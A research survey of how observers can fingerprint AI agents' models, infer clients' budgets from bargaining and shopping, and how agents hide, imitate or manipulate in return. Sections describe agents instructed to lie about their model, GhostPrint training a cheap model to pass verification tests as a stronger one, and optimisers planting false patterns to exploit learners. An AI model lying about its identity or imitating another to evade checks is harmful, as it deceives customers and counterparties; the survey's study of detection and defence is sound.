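An observer on the network can learn about an agent without seeing its actions or words, because encryption hides the content of traffic but not its size and timing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied encrypted traffic between people and their agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. An agent that draws a picture, for instance, sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data.

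The AgentPrint system distinguished 50 agent applications with a macro F1 of 0.87. It identifies the application, such as a coding assistant or a literature search tool, not the model behind it.

The agents a person uses also reveal something about their occupation. AgentPrint predicted which of 12 occupational groups simulated users belonged to. Its top three predictions included the right group 59% of the time for all occupations and 74% of the time for occupations with more use for language models, compared with 25% for three random guesses. For 49 real people, its top three included the right group 69% of the time, based on which agents they preferred to use.

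The four kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | What it identifies | Candidates | Result | With a harness missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and pauses on web pages | Model | 14 | 0.73–0.79 macro F1 | About chance |
| Coding tasks (LIDAR) | Model | 24 | 91–99% correct | Not tested |
| Text sent to decoy servers | Model | 15 | 45–54% correct | 41–51% correct |
| Encrypted traffic (AgentPrint) | Application | 50 | 0.87 macro F1 | Does not apply |

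The results suggest that an observer who can choose the agent's tasks has a large advantage, but they aren't a fair ranking of the methods because the candidate models and tasks differ.

### Language models recognising each other

An agent without a trained classifier could use its own language model to identify the model behind another agent. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model read a single answer by another and chose the other model's family from a list. The answers included mathematical solutions, code, summaries, conversation, and views on politics and moral questions.

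Models were best at recognising their own family, and many did so more than 90% of the time. But a model that always named its own family would do so 100% of the time. If all nine models supplied the same number of answers and two of them were GPT models, a GPT model that always answered "GPT" would have an F1 of about 0.36. The GPT models' actual F1 for their own family on mathematics was 0.37, so at least in that case, the apparent self-recognition may be little more than a tendency to answer "GPT".

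The models were poor at recognising other families. GPT models were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because so much of their text is in other models' training data. Familiarity also seemed to matter more generally, since the models were right about 33.8% of targets released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of newer ones. Random guessing among five families would be right 20% of the time, so the models seem to have known nothing useful about the newer targets. A model that can search the web might do better.

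Models behaved differently when researchers told them which model they were interacting with. In one experiment, a model wrote explanations to help another solve mathematics problems. When the helper knew the solver's name, weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%, apparently because the helper gave them more structured explanations. Stronger solvers gained almost nothing.

In another experiment, a model answered the same question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answers and once not. Most judges preferred the answers written with them in mind. But DeepSeek did worse when it knew it would be judging its own answers.

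These models are now old, and the experiments used only 100 examples from each set of questions. Still, the results suggest that the models' main weakness was identifying their partner, because they could often use the partner's identity once they had it. A website or negotiating agent could get around that weakness by running a separate classifier and adding its output to the prompt.

### Hiding the fingerprint

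Because timing is such a strong clue, an agent could try to hide its model by pausing at random between actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that these pauses made a classifier trained on normal visits much less accurate. But when they retrained it on visits with delays, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used.

Another option is to make all agents browse in the same way. The researchers told four models to make one short search, look at the results in order, avoid revisiting pages and take one action at a time. These are the macro F1 scores on shopping tasks, where guessing would score 0.25:

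| Classifier's training visits | Ordinary instructions | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Standard procedure | Not tested | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The standard procedure made the agents look unfamiliar to the original classifier but left differences between them. After retraining, the classifier identified them slightly better than it had on ordinary visits. The procedure relied on the agents to follow it voluntarily, so software that enforced identical timing and clicks might hide them better.

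To retrain, the observer needs labelled visits by agents that use the defence. A website can produce these itself if the defence is public. This would be harder if the agent's owner kept the defence private and changed it from time to time.

A private harness might offer more protection, since changing the harness alone reduced the accuracy of the website's classifier to chance. But a harness that only one company uses could identify the company. An observer could then pool the records of all that company's agents, which may share instructions as well as a model. Those records could be better evidence than records of the model in general.

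Telling an agent to lie about its model hides the model only from observers who believe the agent. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models a false name to use, the share of attacks in which the stated name was correct fell from 95% to 8%, while identification from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Their standard method also failed, because it trusts any plausible name and looks at style only when there isn't one. An observer who suspects deception should therefore give more weight to behaviour than to a stated name.

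A similar instruction had little effect on LIDAR's accuracy. In a test with six models, accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97% to 92% in another.

### Imitating another model

An agent could also try to look like a different model, which can leave the observer worse off than hiding does. If the scissors-heavy agent in the earlier two-model example imitates the rock-heavy model's fingerprint, the observer plays paper and loses 0.25 a round. An observer who knew it couldn't identify the model would have played rock and won 0.25.

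*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies how a dishonest company could charge for a strong model but run a cheaper one that imitates it. Its method, GhostPrint, trains the cheap model on the strong model's answers to the kinds of questions customers use as checks. The cheap model also writes several answers to each question, and GhostPrint trains it on the one that best fools a copy of the customer's test. The training changes only a small add-on to the model, which keeps the cost down.

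They tried it against three tests. LLMmap asks questions designed to reveal a model's identity and chooses among 52 models. LLM-idiosyncrasies looks at ordinary answers and decides between two models. Model Equality Testing checks statistically whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. The table shows how often the cheap model passed as the strong one:

| Test | Without GhostPrint, same family | With GhostPrint, same family | With GhostPrint, different family |
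|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 0–6% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7–29% | 59–71% | 95–97% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7–43% | 23–60% | 7–33% |

Imitating a model from another family almost never fooled LLMmap but almost always fooled LLM-idiosyncrasies, possibly because LLM-idiosyncrasies chooses between only two answers. The cheap model then passes as soon as its text stops resembling its usual output, whereas LLMmap can attribute the same text to any of 50 other models. An observer worried about imitation should therefore compare an agent with many models, not only the one it claims to be.

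The imitation did not make the cheap model more capable. On a general knowledge test, the smaller Gemma model scored 37.9% before the training and 38.1% after, compared with 58.7% for the model it imitated. A customer could expose the imitation by setting problems that only the stronger model can solve.

The researchers also give a mathematical reason why imitation works on a narrow set of questions. They consider a single layer of each network, which multiplies its input by a table of numbers. The add-on can correct the difference between the two layers, R, but only in r independent directions. With the best correction, the average squared error that remains is at most

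‖R‖² × (λ₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + λ₍ᵣ₊₂₎ + …)

Here ‖R‖ is the most that the difference can stretch an input of length 1, and each λ measures how much the test questions vary in one direction, ordered from largest to smallest. If the add-on covers eight directions that contain 95% of the variation in the questions, only the other 5% contributes to the limit on the error. If the questions vary more widely, more of the variation falls outside those eight directions and the imitation can be less accurate. An add-on that is small compared with the gap between the models can't remove the error for every possible input.

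The proof covers only one layer of a network, and the experiments used models from 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters. GhostPrint also imitates answers to questions. Neither the GhostPrint paper nor the LIDAR paper tests whether a model can learn to imitate another model's actions over a long task, which may be harder because each action affects what happens next.

### Proving which model is running

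Cryptography can replace some of this guesswork when an agent wants others to know its model. Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that passes requests to different companies. The router can read all the traffic and could secretly send a request to a cheaper provider. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents a system that prevents this.

In TrustedARI, the agent and the router set up the encrypted connection together, each holding part of the secret key. The agent can check the identity of the company at the other end, and the router can't read or change the request or the reply. For billing, the agent sends the router the usage figure with a cryptographic proof that it matches the company's encrypted reply. Building a request privately adds about 0.19 seconds of computing time, and the companies that run the models don't have to change anything.

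But TrustedARI assumes that those companies are honest. It can show that a request reached the right company, but not which model the company used to answer it, so it doesn't protect against a provider that uses GhostPrint. The proof is also for the agent itself, and gives a trading partner no information.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes that an agent carry an identity document listing its components, such as its model and the service that runs it, along with the information needed to verify each one. A trading partner could then check whether a particular output came from the agent described in the document, without trusting whoever hosts it. Registered identities could build on such documents. An agent that wants to stay anonymous could decline to show one, and an observer would have to go back to studying its behaviour.

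## Inferring prices and preferences from bargaining and buying

A seller might be able to infer how much an agent's client would pay from the client's past purchases, the offers the agent makes, or the questions it asks, but not from knowing which model runs the agent.

### Pricing on past purchases

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, under the name behaviour-based pricing, where a seller charges customers different prices depending on what they bought before. Suppose a buyer can purchase the same good in each of two periods. The good costs the seller nothing to supply and is worth either $10 or $6 to the buyer, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which.

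Without records, the seller has to charge everyone the same price. A price of $10 sells half the time and earns $5 a period on average, while a price of $6 always sells. The seller therefore charges $6 in both periods and earns $12.

With records, the seller can start at $10. A short-sighted buyer, who considers only today's price, accepts if the good is worth $10 and refuses if it is worth $6. The seller then charges $10 again after a sale and $6 after a refusal, so it earns either $20 or $6, an average of $13. The buyer's average gain falls from $4 to nothing. Only $1 of that goes to the seller, and the other $3 is lost because the buyer with the lower value now buys once instead of twice.

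A patient buyer who values the good at $10 anticipates this. Accepting a first price of p gains the buyer $10 − p now and nothing later, while refusing brings the second price down to $6 and gains the buyer $4. The buyer therefore refuses any first price above $6. If the seller first charges $10, everyone refuses and it earns only $6. If it first charges $6, everyone buys, the seller learns nothing from the record, and it earns $12 as before.

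*Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) proves that records never help the seller in this kind of model if all buyers are patient, even if the seller can commit to prices in advance. In the example, the best plan that separates the two kinds of buyer charges $16 in total for two purchases and $6 for one. It earns $11 on average, halfway between the $10 from always charging $10 and the $12 from always charging $6. The midpoint of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so one of the fixed prices always does at least as well.

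Records become profitable again if enough buyers are short-sighted. A seller who starts at $10 earns 6 + 7m, where m is the share of short-sighted buyers. This is more than $12 only when m is above 6/7, or about 86%. Patient buyers who value the good at $10 are then also worse off, because they get it at $6 once instead of twice.

Buyers face what economists call the ratchet effect when an earlier purchase reveals how much they would pay and leaves them worse off later. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, show that a seller can earn less by keeping records of purchases, because buyers try to avoid this effect. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and buyers care almost as much about the second purchase as the first. Without records, the seller charges $5 both times and earns $5 per buyer. With records, the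 seller does best by charging $3 at first, then $6 to those who bought and $3 to those who didn't, which earns $4.50 per buyer. The seller would be better off if it could credibly promise to ignore the records. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* reaches a similar conclusion about sellers who can't make that promise.

A record can still raise the seller's profit if it helps the seller improve its product. Suppose the first purchase lets the seller tailor the second, which is then worth $14 to the high-value buyer and still $6 to the other. The seller can charge $6 for the first purchase and $14 for the second, earning $13 per buyer on average, even if buyers are patient.

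Whether an AI agent is patient depends on how its owner sets it up. An agent that judges each purchase separately is short-sighted in this sense, even if its client is willing to wait for a better price. The seller must also be able to recognise a returning client. *Private Again* (2026) argues that AI agents will prevent this, because each session starts without a history and has no lasting link to the person behind it. That may be true of some agents, but one that logs in to the client's account or always uses the same credit card is easy to recognise. Even an agent with no history has to make offers or ask questions, which can reveal a lot in a single session.

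### What a series of offers reveals

Cryptography can keep a budget out of the messages two agents exchange. In the system Roy and Singh (2026) describe in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, a zero-knowledge proof shows that each offer is within the client's limits without revealing them. But Roy and Singh acknowledge that the proofs don't hide shrinking concessions like those that revealed the budget in the insurance example. They don't hide timing either, and a quick reply suggests that the terms are acceptable.

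Rani measured this leak and tried to reduce it. The simulated buyer's agent makes its offer in round t using this formula:

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

Here o₁ is the starting point, θ is the client's budget, T is the maximum number of rounds, and α controls how quickly the agent concedes. With a starting point of $2,400, a budget of $3,000, three rounds and α equal to 1, the agent offers $2,600, then $2,800, then $3,000. An observer who sees the last round can learn the budget directly from the offer.

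Rani generated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of machine-learning model to estimate the budget from the offers, their timing and the outcome. The models' estimates were within $300 of the actual budget (5% of the range) 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that close about 10% of the time.

A seller can also act on such clues during a negotiation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a language model to sell to one of three buyers with hidden budgets. All three must open at around 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first bids don't reveal who can pay most, and the seller has too few messages to pursue everyone fully. In one transcript, two buyers stopped raising their bids, so the trained seller used its remaining messages on the third and sold to that buyer, who had the largest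 budget, $38.37. In a transcript from before training, the seller closed early with a buyer who didn't have the largest budget, at a price close to the seller's cost. These are single examples, but they show a seller identifying an individual buyer's ability to pay and profiting from it.

A seller can get a good deal by bargaining stubbornly, even if it estimated the buyer's budget badly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) therefore requires negotiating agents to state an estimate of the other side's reservation price with each move. The other side doesn't see the estimate, so researchers can check it separately from the deal.

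### Hiding the budget with random noise

Rani's defence adds random noise to the offers and uses differential privacy to describe how much they can still reveal. Differential privacy limits how strongly the output of a random process can depend on a secret. For any two budgets θ and θ′ that differ by no more than Δ, and any set S of possible offer sequences, it requires:

Pr(offers in S, given θ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(offers in S, given θ′) + δ

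A small ε means the two budgets produce nearly the same offers, and δ allows for rare exceptions. Suppose an observer initially thinks budgets of $2,900 and $3,000 are equally likely. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no sequence of offers can raise the probability of either one above 52.5%. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%.

The noise has an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) that shrinks from round to round:

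σₜ = σₘₐₓ × (1 − t/T)^β

Larger values of β make the spread of the noise shrink faster. Early offers get the most noise because, according to Rani, they reveal the most about the budget, while less noise later makes it easier to close the deal. With three rounds, σₘₐₓ at 0.25 and β at 1, the spread is 0.167, then 0.083, then 0. Since an offer without noise has no protection, Rani sets a minimum spread of 0.05, or $300 if 1 stands for the full range of budgets. If the noise pushes an offer above the client's budget, the agent lowers the offer to the budget.

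These are the results with σₘₐₓ at 0.25:

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Budget inferred by XGBoost | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Budget inferred by random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Budget inferred by neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the budget | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The noise roughly halved the observers' accuracy, but the share of negotiations that failed rose from about 3% to about 10%, and negotiations took about 43% longer.

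Rani counts the higher final price as a small improvement, but it leaves a buyer worse off. On a $3,000 budget, the average price rises from $2,670 to $2,724. With σₘₐₓ at 1, the observers' average accuracy falls to 26.5%, but the client pays 95.4% of the budget, or $2,862. The client therefore gains privacy partly by spending more of the money that privacy was supposed to protect.

### How well the noise protects the budget

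All the negotiations were synthetic, and the agent's formula makes it concede all the way to its limit. A real agent could refuse to go above $2,800 on a $3,000 budget. This would hide the limit without any noise, but the agent would lose some deals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much ordinary agents leak, or how much of the leak a less generous bargaining strategy would remove.

The observers were also at a disadvantage because they trained on negotiations without noise and then had to interpret negotiations with it. Retraining largely defeated the random pauses that Lugoloobi and colleagues tried. Rani tested a neural network that adapts to the noise, but its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.1%. The random forest reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adaptive network was probably not the strongest attack available.

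The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to the agent in the experiments. The proof assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public ceiling no lower than the budget, such as $8,000, but the agent in the experiments caps them at the budget itself. In the last round, its offer is the whole budget plus noise. The noise is positive about half the time, and the agent then cuts the offer back to exactly the budget, $3,000. A public ceiling would prevent this, but the agent would then offer more than the client's budget in about half of the negotiations that reached the last round.

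Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak. Rani estimates the privacy loss in each round as Δ/σₜ and adds up the rounds. The experiments set Δ to 1, so the last round alone adds 1/0.05, or 20. The first two rounds add at least 4 each, which brings ε to at least 28. At that level, a set of offers can be more than a trillion times as likely under one budget as under another. ε is this high partly because Δ seems to cover the whole range, so the agent has to make a $2,000 client look like an $8,000 one. The privacy loss between budgets a few hundred dollars apart would be much smaller. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies on the observers' lower accuracy as practical evidence of protection.

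The protection also weakens if the same client bargains repeatedly, because an observer can combine the records. Suppose a client with a fixed budget reaches the last round in four negotiations. Since the agent never offers more than the budget and has a 50% chance of offering exactly that amount each time, there is about a 94% chance that the highest offer equals the budget. With a public ceiling, the observer could average the last offers instead. Averaging nine would reduce a typical error from $300 to $100. Rani notes that the privacy losses from separate negotiations add up, and leaves the study of observers who deliberately probe for the budget to future work.

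### What an agent's way of shopping reveals

Even an agent that makes no offers can reveal how much its client would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for headphones in a conversation of up to four turns with a selling agent. Some buyers' agents received a description of the client, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar amount. Others received only a maximum budget and an order to keep it secret. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the client would pay.

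The researchers had assigned each description a value between $50 and $500. They also tested whether the estimates depended on the client's identity by removing details such as occupation, hobbies and possessions from the conversations. These are the average estimates from 60 conversations per cell:

| Assigned value or actual budget | Description | Description, identity details removed | Secret budget |
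|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |

With a description, the estimate rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar of assigned value, compared with $0.21 for a secret budget. Removing the identity details lowered the $1.00 figure only to $0.93. The agents still asked different questions and reacted differently to prices. The student's agent expressed concern about a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and didn't object to a $400 price. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, because the agent reveals the client's situation by playing its role faithfully.

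The estimates were more reliable for ranking clients than for setting prices. Only 58% of the estimates based on descriptions were within 25% of the assigned value, and the average estimate was too high for all six descriptions. For the consultant with an assigned value of $200, the estimate was $260, so a seller who charged that much would lose the sale. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the conversations, the estimates stayed in the right order but became far too high, reaching $1,390 for the audiophile. The estimating agent therefore seems to have relied on the prices in the conversations to set the scale of its estimates.

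The assigned values are also a poor proxy for what real clients would pay. Nobody measured how much a graduate student or an audiophile would spend, and the agents given descriptions had no maximum price to hide. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so its estimates may partly reflect stereotypes it had also applied when bargaining. Descriptions that the researchers considered equivalent could produce very different estimates. Three clients with an assigned value of $300 received average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

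Alavi and Nozari conclude that privacy instructions can't stop this kind of leak. They didn't test that directly, because none of the agents with descriptions was told to hide how much the client might spend. They suggest passing only a generic request to the agent that deals with the seller, varying the client's profile between sessions, or pooling buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. They haven't tested these defences either. A generic request would also give the agent less information about what the client wants.

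The seller in this experiment offered everyone the same five products, could give a discount of up to 10%, and never used an estimate to set a price. The study is therefore evidence that a conversation can reveal roughly what kind of budget a client has, but not that a seller can profit from the information.

### Biases that agents on the same model share

Most experiments with AI shoppers measure the habits of a whole model. A seller can exploit those habits without knowing anything about a particular client.

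Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. Three models each chose one of eight products on a page, while the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. The table shows how often a model would choose a product after one change if it originally chose that product 10% of the time:

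| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all preferred products in the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, a product that moved there from the bottom row could cost about twice as much without losing sales, but for Gemini it could cost only 17% more. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the left-hand column, while Claude preferred the two middle columns. Telling the models to ignore position did little to change these preferences.

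The researchers then showed a seller's agent the listings and each product's share of the models' purchases, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite significantly increased sales in a quarter of the combinations of product category and model. The average gain over all combinations was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. The seller's agent never saw a particular client's history, so this is evidence that sellers can adapt to a model, but not that they can profile individuals.

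Knowledge of a model's preferences can suddenly become outdated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted between products.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a sales claim is worth in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the price increase that offset each claim for headphones. Jev is a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text.

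| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% | 0.3% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 with GPT-4o. The low-stock claim was worth only about $2, although GPT-4o chose the product with that claim in 95% of trials when the prices were equal. Counting choices at equal prices can therefore make a weak claim look almost as effective as a strong one.

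A seller who has identified a visitor's model could use a table like this to choose which claim to display. But a high figure can also mean that price has little effect on the model's choices. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, for instance, Nova Micro still chose it 44% of the time. Responding to a claim also isn't always a mistake, since a recommendation from experts may be useful information about quality. The audit ran 113,472 trials, but it used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and most of the models it tested are now old.

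Sellers may not have to study a model's habits deliberately. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to earn the most from a biased AI buyer. The platform controlled the rankings, and the sellers controlled their descriptions and paid for prominence. When both learned, consumers' average gain, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1%. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking products by quality, the gain rose by 9.6%. Better products earned higher margins in the simulation, so their sellers could afford to promote them more.

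The simulated buyer was a fixed formula with biases based partly on the ACES results. It couldn't learn from bad purchases or change how it chose, so the 37.1% loss is an estimate for buyers who never adapt while everyone else does.

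## How an agent plays when it knows its record will be read

An agent that expects others to read its record has a reason to change how it plays. It can choose a strategy that nobody can exploit, plant false patterns in the record, or deliberately make itself predictable. The best choice depends largely on how much its interests conflict with the other side's.

### Playing a strategy that nobody can exploit

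In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can publish its equilibrium strategy without losing anything. For each strategy it could play, the agent works out the lowest average payoff that any opponent could hold it to, and then picks the strategy with the highest of these:

v₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

An opponent who reads the strategy can do no more than choose the σ₂ that hurts the agent most, and the calculation already allows for that.

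The agent must still keep each random choice secret. It can announce that it plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but not that its next move is rock. Language models struggle to produce the probabilities they are asked for, so an agent would do better to let its harness draw the moves with a random number generator.

Playing this safely wins less against weak players. In the AlphaExploitem tests in Leduc hold'em, equilibrium play won about a quarter as much from the weak training opponents as best responses did. Safe exploitation can recover some of the difference.

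With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random, everyone breaks even on average, and this is an equilibrium. But if two players always match each other, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. Two copies of a model might match each other without communicating, because copies often make the same choice when they get the same input.

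The guarantee can also fail when the players' interests partly coincide. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, give the example of an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian who wants to cross the road. They decide at the same moment, and the table shows the car's payoff followed by the pedestrian's:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
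| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The car loses 8 if it has to make an emergency stop, and a pedestrian who crosses without waiting risks a fine. In the only equilibrium, the car stops half the time, the pedestrian waits 80% of the time, and the car averages 0. Because the car stops half the time, the pedestrian averages 1 whether they wait or cross. They could switch to always crossing and lose nothing, but the car's average would fall to −4. In a zero-sum game, a change that left the pedestrian's average the same would also leave the car's the same.

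### Planting a pattern and then breaking it

An agent can mislead an opponent through its record by playing rock until the opponent settles on paper, then switching to scissors. Researchers use "optimiser" for a player who plans such moves and "learner" for one who adapts to past rounds by a fixed rule.

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other side. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. Such a learner has to randomise. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every deterministic rule can fail, because an opponent who can predict the next move can make it the wrong one every time. Exponential weights, a common no-regret rule, makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far.

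In zero-sum games, low regret is enough to protect a learner in the long run. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimiser playing a no-regret learner can't average more than the value of the game once the match is long enough. The optimiser can still gain something during the match. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an optimiser can force a common family of learners into a total regret of at least about the larger of C₁/η and C₂ηT. T is the number of rounds, η is how fast the learner adapts, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. With the best choice of η, the total grows with the square root of T, so the average per round still goes to zero.

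In other games, an optimiser can do much better. The following example is a version of one by Deng and colleagues, with the optimiser's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the optimiser has to announce a fixed strategy and the learner plays the best response. If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and the optimiser gets −2. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0. The most the optimiser can earn this way, called its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

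Now suppose they play 200 rounds. The learner starts with Left and then always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, changing only when another action is strictly ahead. The optimiser plays Top for 100 rounds and Bottom for 100. These are the totals that each of the learner's actions would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
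| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| 111 | −1 | −89 | 0 | Right |
| 200 | −90 | 0 | 0 | Match over |

The optimiser earns nothing for 111 rounds and then 2 a round for 89 rounds, for a total of 178, or 0.89 a round. The learner ends with −1. The best single action would have earned it 0, so its regret over the whole match is only 1. It could have earned another 89 by playing Middle instead of Right, but the 100 rounds of Top made Middle look so bad that the learner never tried it.

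The learner in this example is deterministic. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can also beat the Stackelberg value against randomising learners that mostly play whatever has done best so far, including those that use exponential weights. Hartline describes earlier work by Braverman and others in which a seller facing a buyer who learns this way can extract the buyer's entire gain from trade, which is more than any fixed price would earn.

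### Learning rules that resist manipulation

A learner can protect itself by also keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each action, every time it played it, with one fixed alternative. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner 89, so its swap regret is high even though its ordinary regret is 1.

Hartline explains why a learner with low swap regret would escape the trap. The learner keeps a separate account for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new account in which Middle soon looks better, so it switches again and the optimiser gets −2 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Conversely, according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form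 Games* (2025), any no-regret rule that resists manipulation in every such game must have low swap regret. A standard method converts an ordinary no-regret rule into one with low swap regret, so any agent that uses an explicit learning rule can have this protection.

A learner that adapts faster can still be exploited. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a game in which each player has three actions and the learner steadily shifts towards whatever currently works. The optimiser waits until the learner has moved completely to the best reply, then changes its own action, and keeps repeating this. It averages 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

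Hartline notes that low swap regret is also not enough in games with private information or several stages, which would include poker and most bargaining. These games need stronger conditions. Budgets cause a different problem because money spent in one round isn't available in the next. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have budgets, the method that prevents manipulation no longer keeps regret low, so a learner needs separate methods for preventing manipulation and keeping regret low.

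Learners that would each be safe alone can also be manipulated as a group. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace whose owner can study all its sellers' pricing algorithms. They show that the owner may still be able to manipulate the group even if every seller has low swap regret. They construct algorithms that protect the group, but these must compute an equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method exists for all games. Sellers could avoid the problem by sharing secret random numbers, but rivals may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

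Manipulation is difficult for the optimiser too. It has to know the learner's rule or guess it well. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimiser that receives advice about the rule. Identifying an agent's model might provide such advice. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that, outside zero-sum games, finding a nearly optimal plan can be computationally hard even with full knowledge. A simple plan, like switching halfway, can still be profitable.

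The optimiser also benefits from knowing when the match will end. If the example continued past round 200 and the optimiser kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle and the optimiser would lose 2 a round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites work on repeated contracts in which uncertainty about when the interaction would end reduced the manipulator's advantage. A learner might therefore protect itself a little by not revealing how long it plans to keep trading.

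These theorems concern explicit algorithms, which a language-model agent might not follow. But the programs that best predicted several models' play in rock-paper-scissors kept a running tally of the opponent's moves. An agent that relies on such a tally might be fooled in the same way.

### Being hard to read

An agent can make its strategy hard to infer by adding randomness to its behaviour, without planting a false pattern. Karabag and colleagues cite studies of this approach, including one in which a household uses a battery to hide its electricity use from a smart meter. These studies use Fisher information to measure how much behaviour reveals. It is low when observations are little help in estimating the quantity an observer wants to know.

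If an agent chooses between two actions and takes the first with probability p, each observed choice has a Fisher information of 1/(p(1 − p)) about p, which is lowest when p is 50%. After 100 choices, an observer's estimate of p is typically off by 5 percentage points if p is 50% and by 3 points if p is 90%. Both errors halve after 400 choices, so randomness slows the observer but doesn't stop it. Randomness can also lose money, because a seller's agent that gives random discounts to hide its rule will give some to buyers who would have paid the full price. The noise in Rani's bargaining experiment involved a similar trade-off.

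### Detecting deception without understanding it

An agent that suspects manipulation may not be able to work out what the other side is doing. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, using agents that reason about each other to different depths. The simplest agents only react. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others only react, and an agent at depth 1 assumes that others are at depth 0. The agent at depth 1 can therefore plan how its actions will change the other's beliefs. The agent at depth 0 can't represent such a plan, so it can't detect one through ordinary Bayesian updating.

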